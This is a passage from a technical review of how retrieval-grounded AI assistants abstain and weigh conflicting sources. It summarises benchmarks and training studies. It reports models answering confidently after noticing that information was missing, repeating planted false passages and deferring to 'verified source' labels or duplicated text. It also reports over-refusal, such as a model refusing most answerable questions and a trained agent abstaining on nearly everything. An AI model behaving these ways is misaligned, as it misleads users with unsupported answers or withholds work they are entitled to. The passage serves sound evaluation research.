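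Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were based on.

More recently, *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on one data set for each of the benchmark's six kinds of unanswerable question. The table shows the results converted to answer-when-absent rates.

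| Why the question has no answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Gemini 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 0.0 | 4.3 | 17.4 |
| The user's intent is unclear | 0.0 | 15.7 | 3.9 |
| The answer changed after training | 26.8 | 64.3 | 80.4 |
| The context lacks a necessary detail | 37.7 | 32.1 | 37.7 |
| The question has a false premise | 44.4 | 40.7 | 33.3 |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | 14.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 |

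The rows on missing details and false premises are the most relevant to retrieval-grounded assistants, and all three models answered about a third or more of the unanswerable questions in those rows. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per row, so small differences between the models mean little.

The high rates for changed answers may partly be an artefact of the test dates. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a public reimplementation of the benchmark, notes that the original compares answers from October and December 2024, and recommends choosing dates on either side of a model's training cut-off. A model trained on later text may know the new answer, but with the original dates the benchmark would still count that answer as a failure.

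Another weakness is the benchmark's reader, which by default is Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time in the original validation. It also counts a response with caveats as an abstention, which is more lenient than requiring a fixed marker. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on unanswerable questions because they found that models seldom abstained on answerable ones. But when Inspect Evals ran Llama 3.1 8B on a reduced set, only 54% of its abstentions were on unanswerable questions.

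The prompt can greatly affect how often a model abstains. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested small Qwen3 models on maths problems and AbstentionBench questions. Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 47.0% of the unanswerable questions. A two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised this to 74.8%, while the false abstention rate rose only from 0% to 0.6%. Developers should therefore test an assistant with the exact prompt it will use in deployment.

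### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is closer to how a retrieval-grounded assistant works, because every question comes with a passage or set of documents. It started with 200 questions that leading models answered well, and language models altered the question or its documents in 176 ways. Each alteration introduces one of six defects: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that the documents can't settle. Each defect has its own refusal code, much like the markers for Article 12.

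The alterations also come in three strengths. The mildest leave the question answerable, to detect assistants that abstain at any sign of a problem. Four models had to approve every alteration, because models tended to judge their own alterations too leniently. An expert checked 180 altered questions from each half of the benchmark and accepted 93.1% of those with a single passage and 88.3% of those with several documents, so some of the apparent failures may be faults in the test.

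Of the more than 30 models tested, all of them now old, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with a single passage, at 73.0%, but its accuracy fell to 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 was best with several documents, at 47.4%. A refusal counts as correct only if it has the right code, so the models may have refused some of the remaining questions too. GPT-4o, for example, refused all but 4.3% of the unanswerable single-passage questions, but chose the right code just 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

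The models often used the code for missing information as a catch-all, and they almost never recognised when the level of detail was wrong. In the broader version of the Article 12 test, the level of detail is wrong because the regulator links a whole chapter to a whole section. An assistant may correctly abstain there but give the wrong reason, so a tester should score the decision to abstain separately from the marker's explanation.

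The prompt's instructions also affect these results. When Thakur and colleagues tried RefusalBench's prompt, which allows answers only from the supplied context, on their Minecraft questions, the models declined many they could have answered.

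## When assistants answer despite missing evidence

A failed search may return passages that are uninformative, almost contain the answer, or contain a wrong one. Small open models abstain most often when the passages are uninformative and much less often in the other two cases. Telling them to abstain only partly helps.

### Relevant passages that don't settle the question

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so software can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency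 labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

The researchers then compared the models' answers with and without retrieved passages. The passages made the models more accurate overall but less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this fall is desirable, since many passages did contain the answer, but wrong answers can rise too. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that the open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient passages may also have been harder, which could explain some of the increase. All of these results come from models that are now old.

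When the passages were insufficient, the models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, so an assistant that always abstained in such cases would lose those correct answers. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, sometimes the passage filled a gap in what it had learned, and sometimes it guessed right on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict wrong answers from two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. At a given abstention rate, the classifier raised the share of the model's answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model, compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma on one of the three data sets.

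The simple rule may still be better for official mappings. A user who asks what the regulator has issued needs a source to use the answer, and an answer from memory doesn't provide one, even if it is correct.

### Passages that name only a broader category

Models are more likely to guess from some insufficient passages than from others. For example, the drug lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidaemia, an inherited form of high blood fats. A passage may say only that it treats hyperlipidaemia, which is true but does not identify the form. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested how models respond to such passages in *CLADE*.

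Researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions using facts about drugs and diseases from PrimeKG, a medical database. Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". The accompanying page named the exact disease, named only its family (a broader category), or mentioned neither. The main analysis kept the 481 questions in which all the wrong options were closely related to the right answer.

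| Model | Abstained, uninformative page (%) | Abstained, family-only page (%) | Right when answering, family-only page (%) | Fall in abstention after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8 | 55.3 | 59.4 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 18.1 | 45.5 | 22.1 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 18.2 |

The correction is necessary because the two kinds of page came with different questions. The researchers also asked every question without a page and measured how much the page changed the result. On average, an uninformative page raised abstention by 28.5 points and a family-only page by 14.7, a difference of 13.8 points. Wrong answers account for 7.7 of these points and correct ones for 6.1. The difference varied widely between models, though. Qwen abstained less on the family-only questions even without a page, so the page itself made almost no difference.

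In a second experiment, Rayeed and colleagues kept the questions the same. They took 130 pages that named the exact disease and made two versions of each, one with the disease replaced by its family and one with every sentence that mentioned the disease deleted. The models abstained 17.4 points less often when the page gave the family name than when the sentences were deleted. This time all three models showed the effect, including Qwen.

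Wrong answers made up 5.1 of those 17.4 points, so most of the extra answers were correct. One likely reason is that these questions concerned better-known facts. In a test without pages, Qwen answered 65.7% of the facts that the reference texts state exactly, compared with 39.6% of those where the texts name only the family. The family name may have helped the models recall or narrow down the answer, but the page did not support it.

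Three simple remedies did little. Filtering out low-confidence answers failed because the models were confident even when wrong. Those with 7 to 14 billion parameters assigned their wrong answers average probabilities of 77% to 99%. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, was right in 58.4% of its answers on family-only pages, no better than the 7B version. Telling the models to abstain if a page named only a broad category made them more cautious in general without teaching them to recognise the problem. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on family-only pages, but also by 14.0 points on uninformative pages and 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease.

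The pattern also appeared in questions about which species eat, hunt, infest or pollinate each other. Family-only pages reduced abstention by 14.3 points compared with uninformative ones. The models' answers on those pages were right only 22% to 28% of the time, barely better than picking one of the five species at random.

### From a category to a code

Many registers are hierarchies, so a document often supports a broad category but not the specific code that a form requires. In the Article 12 test, one version of the regulator's table links a whole chapter to the whole of section S-4. An assistant that then picks S-4.2 makes the error that Rayeed and colleagues measured. Short sections may be the riskiest. In the drug experiment, abstention fell by 17 to 18 points for families with up to 20 members. For larger families it fell by only 6.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

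The hierarchy can also help, because it lists the possible answers. Rayeed and colleagues used MONDO, an ontology that arranges diseases in families, to try to recover the exact disease for 410 facts whose texts name only the family. When the software had the right family, its list had a median of 14 diseases and contained the answer 98.5% of the time.

Finding the family was much harder, because an article about a drug also mentions side effects, other illnesses and other uses. When software collected every disease family named in the article, it produced a usable list containing the answer for only 19.8% of the facts, and the whole process recovered a correct disease for 10.0%. When Qwen2.5 7B read the article and chose one family, these figures rose to 30.0% and 26.8%. A recovered disease counted as correct if it was on the list and had the right relationship to the drug, even if it was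 not the one in the question.

Even with the right family, the most accurate way to choose a disease was to ignore the drug and pick the disease with the most abstracts in PubMed. This was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for Qwen. Because this method is a guess based on how much each disease has been studied, an assistant should not present the result as something stated in the document.

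For official codes, it is safer to report the category and leave the specific code empty. The output format for Article 12 could include an extra field for the link between the chapter and section S-4, with `official_control` still null. The user then gets everything the regulator issued and can see that the choice of a control remains open.

### Passages that state a wrong answer

A passage can also seem to answer the question but be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) introduces GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that pairs the same questions with four kinds of context, each with five passages.

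| Context | Passages | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five with the evidence, some repeated | Answer |
| Degraded | Three with the evidence and two related ones without the answer | Answer |
| Missing | Five related ones without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One edited to give a wrong answer and four related ones without the answer | Abstain |

In one example, the question is who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". The original passage names the singer Tami Lynn, and the edited one replaces her with Anne Archer. Software could make this kind of clean swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

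Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most about 1% of the questions with missing evidence, according to the results table (the introduction gives a limit of 3%). When given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

The next table compares this instruction with four other methods. The false abstention rate covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with supportive passages.

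| Method | Answered, misleading (%) | Answered, supportive (%) | False abstention, degraded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2 | 91.7 | 2.2 |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6 | 79.3 | 8.7 |
| Instruction to reason first, then decide | 37.8 | 78.5 | 11.5 |
| Comparison with the model's answer from memory | 13.3 | 33.4 | 55.7 |
| Check of the passages against the answer from memory | 14.0 | 54.7 | 51.4 |

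The last two methods ask the model the question again without documents and, if it answers confidently from memory, check for a conflict. One compares the two answers, and the other uses a separate entailment model to check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both catch many planted errors, but they also discard about half of the correct answers when the passages are degraded. Neither helps when the model has no answer in memory, as with a company's private documents, or when its memory contains the same error as the passage.

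The average of 41.6% also combines two different sets of questions. With the instruction to abstain, the models answered 43% to 74% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, but only 14% to 28% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swap is easier to notice in HotpotQA because its questions require several connected facts. A simpler explanation may be that the models abstained because a passage was missing. Each HotpotQA question has two passages with the necessary evidence, but the misleading context includes only one of them, in edited form.

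### Is abstention the right standard?

GRAB-RAG counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. Yet the prompt's instructions were to use only the provided context and to abstain if it did not contain enough information. The edited passage contained an answer that no other passage contradicted, so it was sufficient by the definition in *Sufficient Context*, and a model that answered "Anne Archer" followed those instructions.

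Developers often want an assistant to repeat what a document says. They may plant a name in a document to check that the assistant reads it. Repeating the name counts as faithful reading in that test, but the same response can count as hallucination in another.

Abstention is more reasonable to expect when the context reveals the error, such as through a date that can't be right or a second passage that disagrees. Otherwise, the protection has to come from outside the passage, such as from a lookup in the official register or control over who can add documents to the collection. About a third of the answers gave neither the planted name nor the correct answer. These are harder to excuse, though some may be shortened forms of the planted name.

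CLADE and GRAB-RAG tested only small open models, with at most 14 billion and 8 billion parameters respectively, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a leading commercial model would make these mistakes. Setiawan cites a 2024 study in which some of the strongest models of the time also followed coherent false passages, but that study did not measure abstention.

### When search makes abstention worse

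Some questions have no answer that any search could find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and tested nine models on them with and without search. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state).

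Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the reported share of correct abstentions on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues describe these changes in relative terms, as a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%. Much of the loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose share fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost only about 2.5 points on average.

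The search results seem to matter more. Six of the models correctly abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence suggested an answer, but on 89% to 99% when all of it indicated that there was none. These were different questions, so the comparison does not prove that the evidence caused the difference. If it did, that would help explain why abstention is difficult, because people mostly write down what they know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the answer was missing.

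For each question, Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents saying that it could not be answered. Correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked these documents too low. Adding a few examples of good abstentions to the prompt worked better. Correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

Some official maps include evidence that no answer exists. The SNOMED CT map, for example, labels concepts that have no ICD-10 code. If a map instead omits the row for such a concept, the assistant has nothing to find.

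### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can detect that information is missing and still answer. Gu and colleagues call this the detection-to-abstention gap. They gave two reasoning models questions with a necessary detail removed, mostly in mathematics, history, science and medicine. A language model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the missing detail, and the final answer showed whether the reasoning model had abstained.

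The researchers compared the original models with three attempts to improve them. The first was a prompt to check for missing information before answering. The second was ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that earn the highest rewards. The third was their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, which trains the model to begin by stating whether the question is "answerable" or "unanswerable", and to stop reasoning and abstain if it is "unanswerable".

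| Model | Method | Noticed the gap (%) | Abstained when unanswerable (%) | False abstention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Ordinary training | 64.7 | 52.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | Original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
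| Qwen3 30B | Prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | Ordinary training | 69.4 | 63.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 5.3 |

The original models answered anyway in about 60% of the cases where they had noticed the problem. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated this, which is partly a result of its format, since the model has to stop after an "unanswerable" verdict. (For Qwen3 after ordinary training, the paper gives the share of noticed gaps as 69.4% in its main table but 77.8% elsewhere.)

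Judge-Then-Solve improved on the prompt much more for DeepSeek than for Qwen3. With DeepSeek, it raised abstention on unanswerable questions by another 35.8 points and false abstentions by 7.2 points. With Qwen3, the increases were only 6.6 and 4.1 points. Qwen3 also detected no more gaps than it did with the prompt, so it still missed the problem in about 27% of unanswerable questions. None of the questions involved retrieval, and gaps may be harder to detect when a search returns something close to the answer.

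### Training that rewards abstention

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every outcome, including abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalised score from the previous section with k = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Pan and colleagues point out that this threshold is the same for every question. They propose making the reward for abstaining depend on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed, from +1 if all of them fail to −1 if all succeed.

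A fixed reward for abstaining can also cause a model to abstain on nearly everything. *KARL* (2026) traces this to a common training method that samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose seven of eight responses are wrong and earn 0, and one abstains and earns 0.05. The average is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0165, so the abstention gets a training signal of (0.05 − 0.00625) / 0.0165 ≈ 2.65. A reward of 0.5 would produce exactly the same signal, so even a tiny reward strongly reinforces abstention on hard questions. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no training signal.

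In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a search agent built on Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 99.9% of questions when the reward for abstaining was only 0.05. This did not happen when the agent had first learned to search from 5,000 worked examples.

Their alternative, AWA-RL, sets a separate reward for each question. The researchers first measure how often the agent answers the question correctly, p, and then set the basic reward for abstaining at:

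1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, called the courage factor, controls how readily the agent abstains. At the preferred value of 0.2, if the agent gets a question right 10% of the time, the reward for abstaining is 1 − 0.1^0.2 ≈ 0.37. An attempt averages only 0.1, so abstaining is the better choice. If the agent is right 50% of the time, the reward for abstaining is about 0.13 and an attempt averages 0.5. The reward for abstaining also falls if the agent abstains more often than expected, and rises if it abstains too little.

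The table shows average results on three sets of questions that require several searches, for the agent that had learned from examples first. The percentage of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| AWA-RL | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

AWA-RL prevented almost as many wrong answers as the fixed reward and kept 4.1 points more of the correct ones. The number of false abstentions depends on how they are defined. The benchmark questions have known answers, so nearly all of the 19.2% could count as false abstentions. But the agent would have got most of those questions wrong, and its correct answers fell by only 2.3 points. The results do not separate questions by whether the search found the evidence, so it is unclear whether the agent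 learned to recognise missing evidence or only which questions tend to be hard.

### What recent system cards report

Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without documents, according to its system card, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes something close to the detection-to-abstention gap. It found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

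*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that the model scored higher than every other Claude model tested on almost all measures of honesty.

Test settings can make hallucination scores hard to compare. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. OpenAI's announcement of the model says its scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much the model reasons before answering. If the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate come from different effort settings, a developer may not be able to get both at once.

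## How models weigh sources of different standing

A search may return a regulator's table and a consultant's table that give different controls for the same article. Without instructions on which source prevails, the model's answer depends on tendencies learned in training. Many models favour official-sounding sources, but including the weaker source twice can reverse the result.

### Which source wins

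In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, organisations, buildings and other things. The two tables in each pair differ in one detail. They could attribute each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. Because the facts and sources are all invented, the models can't have learned the right answer, or anything about a particular newspaper, from training.

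Suppose one table gives Sarah Kim's year of birth as 1986 and another gives 1987. When neither table has a named source, a model assigns 1986 a probability of 55%, perhaps only because that table comes first. When the researchers attribute the 1986 table to a civil registry and the 1987 table to a social media user, the probability of 1986 rises to 70%. The preference for the registry is therefore 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability might rise from 40% to 52%, a preference of 12 points, so the average preference across the two orders is 13.5 points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any bias towards a position or a date.

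All 13 models preferred facts with a source to facts marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred accounts with many followers and newspapers with a large circulation. The preference for large-circulation newspapers disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the size of the number alone did not explain it.

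A registry is usually the better source for a date of birth, but Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Their experiment does not test whether the models choose well.

In another test, the models could also choose "Can't be answered". This is the only defensible answer without sources, because nothing in the tables settles the conflict. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B gave it 43.9% and Llama 3.1 8B gave it 1.5%. Adding sources made little difference for most models. Including a `conflict` status in an output format therefore doesn't ensure that a model will use that status.

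### Repetition can outweigh standing

The researchers next set a government source against social media users who agreed with each other, and measured how much the preference changed from when the source faced a single user.

| Tables that contradict the government source | Average shift (points) | Source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
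| One table that names both users | 6.2 | Government |
| One user's table, printed twice | 30.0 | Social media |

The models were responding mainly to the repeated text. Printing one user's table twice had almost the full effect, even though the second copy adds no evidence. Independent agreement between two people is some evidence that they are right, but a single table with both names, which conveys the same agreement, had little effect.

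Retrieval can easily cause such repetition. In the Article 12 example, the consultant's table might also appear in a slide deck and an internal FAQ, and the search could return all three copies alongside one table from the regulator. Removing duplicates first would help, although copies in real collections are harder to recognise than identical tables. Telling the model to assess credibility and ignore repetition also helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

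Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B to resist repetition. A frozen copy of the model saw each conflict without repetition, and the copy in training learned to match its probabilities both with and without a repeated table. The training minimised:

0.2 × (difference without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When a government source conflicted with a repeated claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Against social media users, the effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

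The training used only newspapers and private persons as sources, but the gain carried over to other kinds. However, these results combine the training with a prompt about credibility, and they come from one small model. The method also preserves the model's original ranking of sources, whether or not that ranking suits the task.

Some newer models do not share this weakness. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found that repeating a report shifted the choices of Claude Opus 4.7 by 17.3 points and those of GPT-6 Sol by 23.0 points in the opposite direction. Most of the other models they measured shifted by less than 5 points.

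### Recognising the better source without following it

Zhang and colleagues also gave models two conflicting sources, one that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and one that had been right in four of eight, which is no better than chance. In separate sessions, they asked the models which source had the better record and which claim to accept. They then swapped the two sources' records. A model that relies entirely on the record should switch its choice every time, which counts as an effect of 100 points.

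| Model | Recognised the better record (%) | Effect of swapping the records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

All six models could identify the better source, but two of them almost ignored it when they chose an answer. Asking an assistant which source is more reliable is therefore a poor way to predict which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models directly which source was more credible, and the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

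Explicit rules for weighing sources can help. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, swapping the records originally had effects of 1.0 and 4.6 points. Restating the facts about the sources in prose raised these to 25.6 and 13.6 points, and organising the facts by source and adding a weighing rule raised them to 64.4 and 65.0. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout, although the rule did lead the model to give more weight to whether agreeing reports came from separate evidence.

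Models give very little weight to the reliability of real news sites. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, for a number, then told them that a named site gave a different one. The size of the models' revisions correlated at 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Larger and newer models were no better at favouring reliable sites. Asking the models to first rate the site raised the correlation with reliability to about 0.09.

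### Labels and technical language

Some labels have a much stronger effect. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that a note beginning "According to the verified source" and giving a wrong answer overturned 45% to 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that false claims were especially influential when the prompt presented them as the official result of a lookup tool. Anyone can write such words into a document, so an assistant should take a source's status from the developer's records, not from the document's description of itself.

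Technical language can have a similar effect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure. One source sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a rate near 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

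When the models reviewed this claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, however, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones, averaged over three subjects. No model distrusted only the impossible statistics, even when a prompt named the exact checks to perform.

### Documents against memory

Developers often tell an assistant to trust its documents, which is risky if a document is wrong. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk in 15 systems. It first recorded which questions each model answered correctly without documents, then supplied a passage edited to support a wrong answer, much like the misleading passages in GRAB-RAG.

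The strict instruction was to use the documents as "the primary source of truth", even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one was to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". The misleading rate is the share of previously correct answers that the model replaced with a planted answer. The table gives this rate for a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the answer within the passage.

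| System | Strict instruction (%) | Soft instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| All seven models reached through an API | 21.9 | 9.8 |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0 | 24.5 |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0 | 37.6 |

Across three sets of questions, the average difference between the two instructions was 10.9 to 13.5 points. The direction was expected, since the strict instruction is to follow the documents. But on the trivia questions, the strict instruction barely changed average accuracy when the documents were correct. In a separate test of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on 500 questions, it raised the misleading rate by 14.0 and 9.7 points and did not clearly help the models correct answers they had got wrong from memory.

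The soft instruction is still a poor choice for official mappings, because the model may never have memorised them or may remember an outdated version. Both instructions also tell the model only whether to trust the documents over its memory, not whether to trust the regulator's table over the consultant's.

### Filtering by reputation

Another option is to remove weak sources before the model answers. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well five models could judge the authority of 10,000 web domains. The models were Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper compared their judgments with PageRank, which scores a site by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from high-scoring sites.

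When the models scored domains in pairs, using only their names, the correlation with PageRank ranged from 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.75 for Qwen3 32B. Scoring ten domains at once took less compute and gave correlations of 0.66 to 0.74. Adding text from the pages lowered the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.63. Yao and colleagues suggest that long extracts lead the models to rely more on style and other surface features.

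Page text did raise Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 37% to 73% in direct comparisons of domains with similar PageRank scores. But 37% is below chance, so the test may partly measure something other than the ability to judge authority.

The researchers then collected 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs, each with ten web pages from high- and low-ranked sites. A model scored the pages by relevance, by usefulness for answering the question, or by authority, which it judged from the web address alone. The table gives the accuracy of answers based on the three highest-scoring pages.

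| Model | No filter (%) | Relevance (%) | Usefulness (%) | Authority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.3 | 45.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 71.8 |

Filtering by authority raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points here, and by 6 to 18 points when the researchers kept only the top page. The paper says all the filters helped, but the relevance filter lowered accuracy for four of the five models. A search has already selected pages for relevance, and a relevant page can still be wrong.

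The test suits an authority filter because the researchers chose topics on which minor websites often spread misinformation. Without a filter, the models also did little better than guessing. The gain could be much smaller for a company's own documents, which may all come from the same domain.

### Prestige is not official standing

PageRank measures prominence, so it can underrate obscure official bodies. The education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, has a PageRank of only 2 in the data, but Qwen3 32B gave its site a 9. Yao and colleagues side with the model, noting that a local government site with few incoming links can still be the definitive authority in its area. PageRank also gives spotify.com a 0, which is implausible for such a well-known site. Yao and colleagues accept that PageRank is sometimes wrong but still treat it as the right answer in their main test, so a model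 that disagrees with it is not necessarily mistaken.

An official web address doesn't make everything published there official either. Suppose an employee of the regulator in the Article 12 example suggests control S-4.9 in a blog post on the regulator's website. A filter that scores domains will treat the post and the regulation alike, although the post is only advice. A model that generally prefers government sources could then report S-4.9 as the regulator's mapping.

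A small association with a little-visited website may publish Standard S. Its register settles whether control S-7.3 exists, even if a dozen famous sites mention that control. But the register can't show which controls the regulator has mapped to Article 12. A source's standing depends on the question as well as the publisher, so a single reputation score can't replace a record of which questions each document can settle.

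## Keeping binding and advisory sources apart

A source's standing is its power to settle a particular question. To determine its standing, a system needs to know who issued the text, where and when it applies, whom it applies to, and whether they have to follow it.

A mapping can be official without being binding. If a regulator publishes a mapping in its guidance, for example, firms may still be free to choose a different control.

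### Binding and advisory text in the same document

The EU's AI Act also has an Article 12 on record-keeping, unrelated to the fictional one. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, developers of high-risk AI systems "shall" make them able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. The duty is binding, but only for high-risk systems covered by the Act. It applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The original 2024 text set earlier dates, so an assistant that retrieves an old copy could cite the right article but give a firm the wrong deadline.

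The Act's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain its purpose, describe the same duty with "should" instead of "shall". They help courts interpret the Act but create no duties of their own. If software splits the Act into passages and labels them all "statute", the assistant can't tell a recital from an article. It also matters which copy the assistant retrieves. Springlex, a website that reproduces the Act, carries a notice that its text has no legal effect and that only the version in the EU's Official Journal is authentic.

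Standards have a similar division. The normative parts contain the requirements a firm must meet to conform, usually with the word "shall". The informative parts, such as notes and many annexes, explain and advise. Suppose the main text of Standard S requires firms to keep logs for 90 days and an informative annex suggests keeping them for a year. An assistant that says Standard S requires a year has cited the right standard but presented advice as a requirement.

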